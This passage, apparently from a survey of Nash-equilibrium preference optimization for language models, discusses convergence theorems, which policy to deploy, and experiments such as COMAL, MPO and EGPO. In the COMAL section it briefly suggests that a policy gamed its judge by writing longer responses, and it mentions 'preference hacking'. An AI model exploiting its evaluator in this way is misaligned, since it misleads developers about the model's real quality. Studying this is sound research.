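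Lee and colleagues assume more about the preferences themselves. Each response has a known vector $\phi(y)$ of $d$ features, and the win probability is a logistic function of $\phi(y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(y')$, where $\Theta$ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. Their greedy method plays the equilibrium of the current estimate against responses from a fixed exploration policy. That policy must cover every direction in feature space, to a degree measured by a number $C_{\min}$, which is at most $1/d$. The one-sided regularized gaps then add up to at most the smaller of two quantities, which are, up to constants,

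$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\tau\,C_{\min}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d^2\sqrt T\,\log T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}} .$$

Wu, Shi, Yang and Shen (2025) gave an earlier bound for greedy sampling that needs no coverage assumption but grows like $e^{9/\tau}$, which is about $10^{39}$ at $\tau = 0.1$. Lee and colleagues replace that factor with $1/C_{\min}$. Ignoring constants, their bound still requires over 8 billion comparisons for a mean one-sided gap of 0.05 with ten features, $C_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.1$.

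| Method | Quantity bounded | Main assumptions | Dependence on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, offline | Regularized gap of the output policy, order √(C/N) | True preferences in a finite class; good coverage | Only through C |
| Ye and colleagues, online | Regret, order √T | Explicit preference model; minimax oracle | Not exponential |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | Sum of one-sided regularized gaps, order (log T)² or √T log T | Known features; exploration policy; equilibrium oracle | 1/τ or none |
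| Nan and colleagues, ENPO | Regret, order √T | Finite policy class containing nearly all exact updates; bounded log-ratios | Not exponential |
| Nan and colleagues, BENPO | Sum of regularized gaps, order log T | True preferences in a finite class; minimax oracle | 1/τ |

None of the four online results bounds the gap of the last policy, because each bounds a sum over policies and any single policy can still be bad. Lee and colleagues' other method explores for $T_0$ comparisons, then computes an equilibrium and keeps that policy. Their theorem implies that this policy has a one-sided regularized gap of order $r\log d/(\tau\,C_{\min}^4\,T_0)$, where $2r$ is the largest rank that $\Theta$ can have. All five results concern the regularized game, so a bound for the original game must also include the bias from the penalty.

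### Why neural policies need separate theorems

In a table with one parameter per response, a trainer can raise the probability of one response without changing the ratios among the others, so the table can represent every exact update. In a neural network, changing the weights to favor one response also affects many others, and the network may be unable to represent the exact update. The regularized payoff is concave in the policy's probabilities but not in the network's weights. Gradient steps can therefore stall at a policy far from the best reply, and the closed-form identities behind the earlier proofs no longer hold.

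The theorems for SPPO and INPO avoid this problem by assuming that the model class contains every exact update. Tiapkin and colleagues instead make an assumption about gradients. They study self-play policy gradient, which draws two responses from the current policy, obtains one comparison between them and takes a gradient step. Apart from scaling and clipping, the gradient it uses is the same as that of the sampled online IPO loss, so the analysis covers a procedure that people can run on a language model. EGPO's equivalence result, by contrast, requires pairs drawn uniformly from all responses.

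Their central condition is an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

$$\|\text{gradient}\|^2 + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{PL}} \;\ge\; 2m\times(\text{one-sided regularized gap}).$$

This condition rules out stalling, because a policy with a large gap must have a large gradient unless the error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is large. Other conditions limit how fast the policy and the payoff change with the parameters. With exact gradients, the final policy's gap shrinks at a linear rate down to a floor of order $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{PL}}/m$. With sampled comparisons, the guarantee holds with high probability if the step size shrinks like $1/t$ and the batch size grows in proportion to $t$.

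The batches grow because of self-play. When the objective is fixed, smaller steps average out the noise. But in self-play a noisy step also moves the opponent. In the proof, this effect and the progress per step are both proportional to the step size, so smaller steps reduce both by the same factor. Larger batches reduce the noise itself. The corresponding error term is of order $1/(\tau mt)$. Since $t$ updates use a number of comparisons proportional to $t^2$, this term shrinks only like one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

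The theorem also requires the earlier condition $\tau m \ge G^2$, where $G$ limits how fast the policy can change. This is very restrictive even when the policy is a table of probabilities. The gradient for each response is proportional to that response's probability, so the least likely response limits $m$. Near the equilibrium, $m$ is at most about $2\tau/n$ for $n$ responses and $G^2 = 1/2$, so the condition requires $\tau \ge \sqrt n/2$. For 1,000 responses, this minimum is about 16, which is thousands of times stronger than the penalties in language-model experiments.

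The proximal version removes this requirement by adding a second KL penalty. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, under the remaining conditions, its final policy converges to the regularized equilibrium with high probability. If the combined penalty has to satisfy the same inequality, the second penalty must be about 160 times as strong as the first for 1,000 responses and $\tau = 0.1$. Each stage is then guaranteed to remove only about 0.3% of the divergence.

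Tiapkin and colleagues verify their conditions for tabular softmax policies without prompts and for certain parameterizations whose gradients carry information about every direction in parameter space, but not for transformers. The constants may depend on the penalty and the reference policy. Their theorem also doesn't directly cover Nash Prox, the version they run on language models, because that version has no separate stages.

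## Which policy is deployed, and what language-model experiments measured

For plain self-play, the theory guarantees a small duality gap only for the average policy, but people usually deploy a single model. They could deploy the average instead, and for runs as short as the published ones this would not take many extra resources. The language-model experiments evaluate the last checkpoint, the best-scoring checkpoint, or a model with averaged weights. Their results show that Nash methods improve language models, but not how small the duality gap is, because win rates against a few other models give only a lower bound on it.

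### What serving the average policy takes

Sampling from the average policy means picking one of the $T$ checkpoints at random and generating the whole response with it, so a response $y$ has probability exactly $\frac1T\sum_t\pi_t(y)$. The theoretical version of SPO by Swamy and colleagues returns this mixture. Only one model runs per response, but all $T$ must be stored. For 42 checkpoints of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that takes about 126 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storage is clearly prohibitive for the tens of thousands of rounds in the theorems, but less clearly so for the ten-epoch runs of Zhou and colleagues, which train only adapters (extra weights on top of a shared base model).

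The developer has to redraw the checkpoint for every response. Suppose a run spends a third of its time on each of the three fixed answers in the running example. A developer who draws one checkpoint at launch and keeps it may deploy a policy that always answers $a$, and $b$ beats that policy 90% of the time.

Several cheaper ways of combining checkpoints produce a different policy. One is to average the checkpoints' next-token probabilities with equal weights. If one checkpoint always writes "heat pump" and another always writes "gas boiler", whatever the first word was, this procedure writes "heat boiler" a quarter of the time. The correct weights change as the response grows:

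$$\bar\pi(\text{next token}\mid\text{prefix}) = \sum_t w_t\,\pi_t(\text{next token}\mid\text{prefix}), \qquad w_t \propto \pi_t(\text{prefix}).$$

After "heat", all the weight is on the first checkpoint. This weighting reproduces the mixture, but every checkpoint has to run at every token, so it takes far more compute than drawing one of them.

A geometric mixture of checkpoints can produce only the responses that every checkpoint can produce. For example, the policies $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ over $(a,b,c)$ have an ordinary average of $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$, with a duality gap of 0.1. Their geometric mixture always answers $c$ and has a gap of 0.6.

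The most common shortcut is to average the models' weights. The result may not match the mixture, but Munos and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it can be a reasonable first-order approximation. The approximation is best when the checkpoints are close together, which is also when averaging changes little.

Distillation would train one new model to imitate the mixture. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses from the mixture minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi)$, and the earlier conversion from divergence to duality gap applies:

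$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) \le \mathrm{gap}(\bar\pi) + \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi)} .$$

To guarantee that distillation adds at most 0.1 to the gap, the divergence must therefore be at most 0.005 per response. For a 200-token response, that averages 0.000025 per token. This requirement is extremely strict, though the actual increase in the gap could be much smaller than the bound.

Distillation doesn't require stored checkpoints, since training already generates responses from each of them. If every round contributes the same number of unfiltered responses, the pooled responses are a sample from the average policy. Existing pipelines would need some changes to produce such a sample. Liu and colleagues, for example, sample five responses at a temperature of 0.8, which favors likely tokens, and keep only the best and the worst.

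Decoding settings also change the deployed policy. If the model is the von Neumann winner $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$ and a developer always takes the most likely answer, the deployed policy always returns $a$ or always returns $c$, with a gap of 0.8 or 0.6. Zhou and colleagues generate training pairs at temperature 2, sampling only from the ten most likely tokens, but evaluate at temperature 1 with different cutoffs.

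### Choosing one checkpoint

As the running example showed, every checkpoint in a plain self-play run can have a larger duality gap than the average policy, so even choosing a checkpoint by its exact gap can give a worse policy than averaging.

In practice, people often choose a policy to deploy by its win rate against the reference policy, which can favor the wrong policies. The next table uses $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ as the reference.

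| Policy | Win rate against the reference | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always *c* | 64.0% | 0.60 |
| Regularized equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 52.1% | 0.059 |
| Von Neumann winner | 50.0% | 0 |
| Uniform | 49.7% | 0.067 |

The von Neumann winner uses every response here, so it ties with every policy, including a poor reference. The policy that always answers $c$ ranks first because $c$ beats $b$, which the reference often answers. It also beats the uniform policy and the regularized equilibrium, and it ties with the von Neumann winner. Its weakness shows only against a policy that answers $a$ often enough. Real references also give many bad answers, so a high win rate against them gives some information about quality, but it doesn't measure how exploitable the new policy is.

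A robot experiment by Swamy and colleagues shows the difference between a single checkpoint and the average of the policies from training. A simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and comparisons are based on its position at the end of the episode. Each position loses to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the center win. The von Neumann winner spreads its end positions evenly around a circle. During training, the robot's end position repeatedly moved around the full circle, so the policies matched the winner on average. A checkpoint that always ended in one slice would lose to a rival that ended one slice further on.

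SPO's theorem covers the mixture, but its practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data. When preferences are cyclic, which policy does best depends on the opponents used in validation.

A tournament between the checkpoints would be a better way to choose. The results form a small preference matrix, and its von Neumann winner assigns each checkpoint a probability. If three checkpoints always answer $a$, $b$ and $c$ respectively, their weights are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, and the resulting mixture solves the game exactly. The winning mixture may need only a few checkpoints, but its guarantee covers only the checkpoints in the tournament and mixtures of them.

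| Method | Policy in the main theorem | Policy in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, Swamy and colleagues | Average | Practical version returns the best on validation data; no language model |
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | Final | Final, after 10,000 gradient steps |
| COMAL, Liu and colleagues | Final | Best and final, from up to 42 iterations |
| MPO, Wang and colleagues | Final | Each of three or four rounds |
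| EGPO, Zhou and colleagues | Final | Best two of ten epochs |
| ENPO, Nan and colleagues | Average, or the checkpoint with the smallest gap | Third and last iteration of a simplified version |

### Nash-MD and averaged weights on summarization

Munos and colleagues trained T5X-Large models to summarize Reddit posts, using a preference model that agreed with human raters on about 78% of high-confidence test comparisons. Their practical algorithm differs from the theorem's Nash-MD in that it takes one policy-gradient step at a time and sets the reference policy's weight in the opponent mixture separately, instead of using $\eta\tau$. They compared 14 policies pairwise, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge, 2,000 samples per pair, and a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

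The best policy was Nash-MD with a reference share of 0.125, which beat all 13 others. It beat the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time and self-play 59.2% of the time. Its smallest margin was against Nash-MD with a share of 0.375, which it beat 53.0% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods heavily and say the experiment is not meant to show that any one method is superior.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also tested averaged weights. Its Nash-EMA algorithm trains the policy against an opponent whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. After training, one can keep either the final policy or the averaged one.

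| Decay rate | Policy kept | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate of its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Final | 46.8% | 60.9% |
| 0.999 | Averaged weights | 47.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.9995 | Final | 32.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.9995 | Averaged weights | 51.0% | 55.3% |

With the slower average (0.9995), the averaged policy beat the final one 65.9% of the time. With the faster one, it won 48.0% of the time, a tie within the margin of error. Averaging can evidently help a lot, but this is only weak evidence for the theory of average policies, because a decay rate of 0.9995 gives most of the weight to roughly the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps, whereas the average in the theorems weights all rounds equally. Weight averaging also smooths out noise in ordinary training, which involves no game or cycle.

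### COMAL's 42 iterations

Of these runs, COMAL's, from October 2024, had the most rounds. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on about 10,000 instructions per iteration from the UltraFeedback dataset. An 8-billion-parameter preference model supplied the training comparisons and also judged the results on instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Using the same model for both is appropriate for measuring how well the methods solve the game they were trained on.

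The experiments used INPO with step sizes of 500 and 100, called small and large regularization respectively. COMAL followed the run with step size 500 for 12 iterations, then replaced the reference policy and reduced the step size to 100. Iterative IPO had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| Method | Against the fine-tuned start: best checkpoint | Against the fine-tuned start: final checkpoint | Loses to COMAL: best checkpoints | Loses to COMAL: final checkpoints |
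|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 67.3% | 67.3% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, step size 100 | 77.0% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, step size 500 | 73.7% | 68.6% | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| COMAL | 74.5% | 74.5% | – | – |

Choosing the policy with the highest win rate against the starting model would have selected INPO with a step size of 100. That run loses to COMAL, and it loses to the other INPO run 53.8% of the time. The margin of error with AlpacaEval's 805 instructions is about 3.5 points. The selected run's lead in win rate against the starting model falls within that margin, but its loss to COMAL exceeds it. COMAL's 51.3% win rate against the best checkpoint of the other INPO run is effectively a tie.

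The final checkpoints differ more because both INPO runs got worse after five passes over the data, while COMAL held up. This suggests COMAL's schedule is more stable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the reference, because COMAL changed its step size at the same time. A run that kept the old reference but reduced the step size after 12 iterations would separate the two effects.

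Iterative IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind after the first pass, as its responses grew rapidly longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The policy seems more likely to have been exploiting its judge's preference for longer responses than cycling around a von Neumann winner, but average win rates can't distinguish the two.

### MPO on safety and general ability

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on safety prompts. GPT-4o compared each round's model with the supervised fine-tuned one. The win rate rose from 51.8% to 69.9% and then 79.5%, while the loss rate fell from 21.7% to 9.6%, with the remaining comparisons tied. The percentages are consistent with a set of 83 questions, which would put the margin of error for the last win rate at about 9 points. Harmfulness scores from a separate model also improved steadily, going from 6.37 before training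 to −11.38 after the third round on one dataset. But such scores put all responses in a single order, so they cannot be used to detect a cycle or a duality gap.

A version without self-play did much worse with the same number of prompts, winning 30.1% of the time and tying 54.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on general preferences risks overfitting to the opponent.

Their ablation with a fixed reference is closest to the theory. The version that updates the reference clearly outperformed the fixed one, which they took as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. An equally good explanation is that each new reference lets the policy move further from the original model, as a weaker penalty would, and the original model had a lot to improve on safety prompts. Comparing MPO against a version with a fixed reference and a smaller $\tau$ would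 show whether updating the reference has any additional benefit.

They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on general prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95. It improved at instruction following but declined on one test of multistep reasoning. These benchmarks measure ability on fixed tasks, not preferences between answers.

### EGPO's ten epochs

Zhou and colleagues (2025) use fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B as both the policy and the judge in their experiments. They treat the judge's preferences as the true preferences, so there is no error from a learned preference model. The prompts are about safety, responses have at most 64 tokens, and $\tau = 0.1$.

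Zhou and colleagues ran each of six algorithms for ten epochs, compared all 60 checkpoints with the reference policy, and kept the best two per algorithm for a tournament. EGPO's best checkpoint, from epoch 8, had a 77.4% win rate against the reference policy. Nash-MD reached 72.9%, online mirror descent 72.8%, and MPO 71.9%.

The choice of checkpoint mattered much more for MPO than for EGPO. MPO's win rate rose from 58.5% to 71.9% between epochs 6 and 7, then fell to 66.3% by epoch 10. EGPO's final checkpoint still had a win rate of 75.2%. The table reports the same win rates used to select the checkpoints, which makes the selected checkpoints look slightly better than they are.

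In the tournament, EGPO beat both Nash-MD checkpoints (win rates of 53.3% and 56.0%) and both MPO checkpoints (50.6% and 53.1%). Each comparison used 100 prompts with ten pairs of responses per prompt, so the lead over MPO could come from the choice of prompts. MPO ranked below Nash-MD by win rate against the reference but beat it in every direct comparison, so here too the win rate against the reference was a poor guide to how the policies do against each other.

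### Exploration and step size in 2026

In June 2026, Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a simplified version of their exploratory method ENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran three iterations with 20,000 prompts each and reported results from the last iteration, averaged over three training runs. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2's win rate against a fixed baseline, adjusted for response length, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

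| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 267 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 533 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 1,067 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

The starting model scored 34.8%, so training with INPO at the largest step size made it worse, which shows that step size matters in practice as well as in the theorems. DENPO's best setting beat INPO's best by 4.6 points, with standard deviations across runs of 1.0 and 0.4 points.

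The training feedback came from a reward model, so the highest-scoring response is a von Neumann winner and the experiment doesn't test cyclic preferences. DENPO's advantage over INPO is evidence about exploration and stability in a game that a reward-based method could also have solved. Tiapkin and colleagues also applied Nash Prox to language models and describe its performance as competitive.

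### What a win-rate table can show about the gap

If some rival beats a policy with probability $w$, the policy's duality gap is at least $2w - 1$. By PaLM 2's judgments, the final Nash-EMA policy with the slower average has a gap of at least 0.46, and its averaged version at least 0.11. INPO's best checkpoint with a step size of 100 has a gap of at least 0.10 under its own judge. (These estimates ignore sampling error.)

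The bound is uninformative for the most successful policies. Nash-MD with a reference share of 0.125, COMAL and EGPO each beat every rival in their tables, which is compatible with any gap from 0 to 1. Robust alignment concerns every possible policy, whereas the result that Liu and colleagues stress, that COMAL's win rate is strictly above 50%, covers only the other checkpoints. In the running example, a policy that always answers $c$ would also beat every rival in a table if the rivals were badly chosen.

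The tables also contain little evidence of cycles. The 14 policies of Munos and colleagues can be ranked so that none beats a higher-ranked one by more than the margin of error. The tournaments of Liu and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues contain no cycles between algorithms either. Cycles among individual responses could still exist, because averaging a policy's results over many prompts can hide them.

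Zhou and colleagues call their judge non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD but beats the reference less often than Nash-MD does. These results don't form a cycle, since both policies beat the reference. The same pattern can occur even with Bradley–Terry preferences. Suppose the reference's answers all score 0, a consistent policy's answers all score 2, and an uneven policy scores 5 on 60% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The consistent policy beats the reference 88% of the time and the uneven policy beats it only 80% of the time, but the uneven policy beats the consistent one 62% of the time.

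A more informative test would freeze the policy and train a rival to beat it. None of the language-model results above for a Nash-trained policy comes from such a test. These papers plot duality gaps only for small games, such as Kuhn poker (Wang and colleagues) and matrices with 10 or 100 responses (Zhou and colleagues).

This test can also fail, since a trained rival's win rate may be low only because the rival trained badly. Munos and colleagues trained one model solely to beat the supervised fine-tuned model. Under the training preferences, including the KL penalty, it scored 93.3% against that target, while the best Nash-MD policy scored 98.6% without training specifically to beat it. The dedicated rival was therefore far from a best reply even by its own objective. One possible reason is that a policy that already wins nearly every comparison gets little further signal from them. The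 shortfall also weakens Munos and colleagues' "preference hacking" explanation for the rival's losses to other models.

An evaluator can tighten the bound with fewer resources by collecting candidate answers from many models, estimating how often each answer beats the policy, and keeping the best one for each prompt. The evaluator then has to measure the selected answers' win rate with new comparisons, because the selection favors answers whose first estimates were high by chance.

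A strong penalty makes it possible to estimate the regularized gap directly. The closed formula for $\mathrm{gap}_\tau$ requires only the policy's divergence from the reference and the average of $e^{(A\pi)_y/\tau}$ over responses from the reference. At $\tau = 0.1$, as in the EGPO experiment, no term in that average exceeds $e^5$, or about 148, so a moderately large sample can estimate it. At $\tau = 0.008$, which Munos and colleagues used, a term can reach $e^{62.5}$, so a single response missing from the sample could dominate the true average.

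The theorems can't supply the information missing from the tables. Even if each of Munos and colleagues' 10,000 gradient steps counted as an exact Nash-MD update with the theorem's step sizes, the bound on the divergence would be 12.5. This allows an excess gap of 5, so the bound is uninformative. The other experiments used either 3 to 42 rounds or ten epochs of gradient steps that only approximate the exact update.
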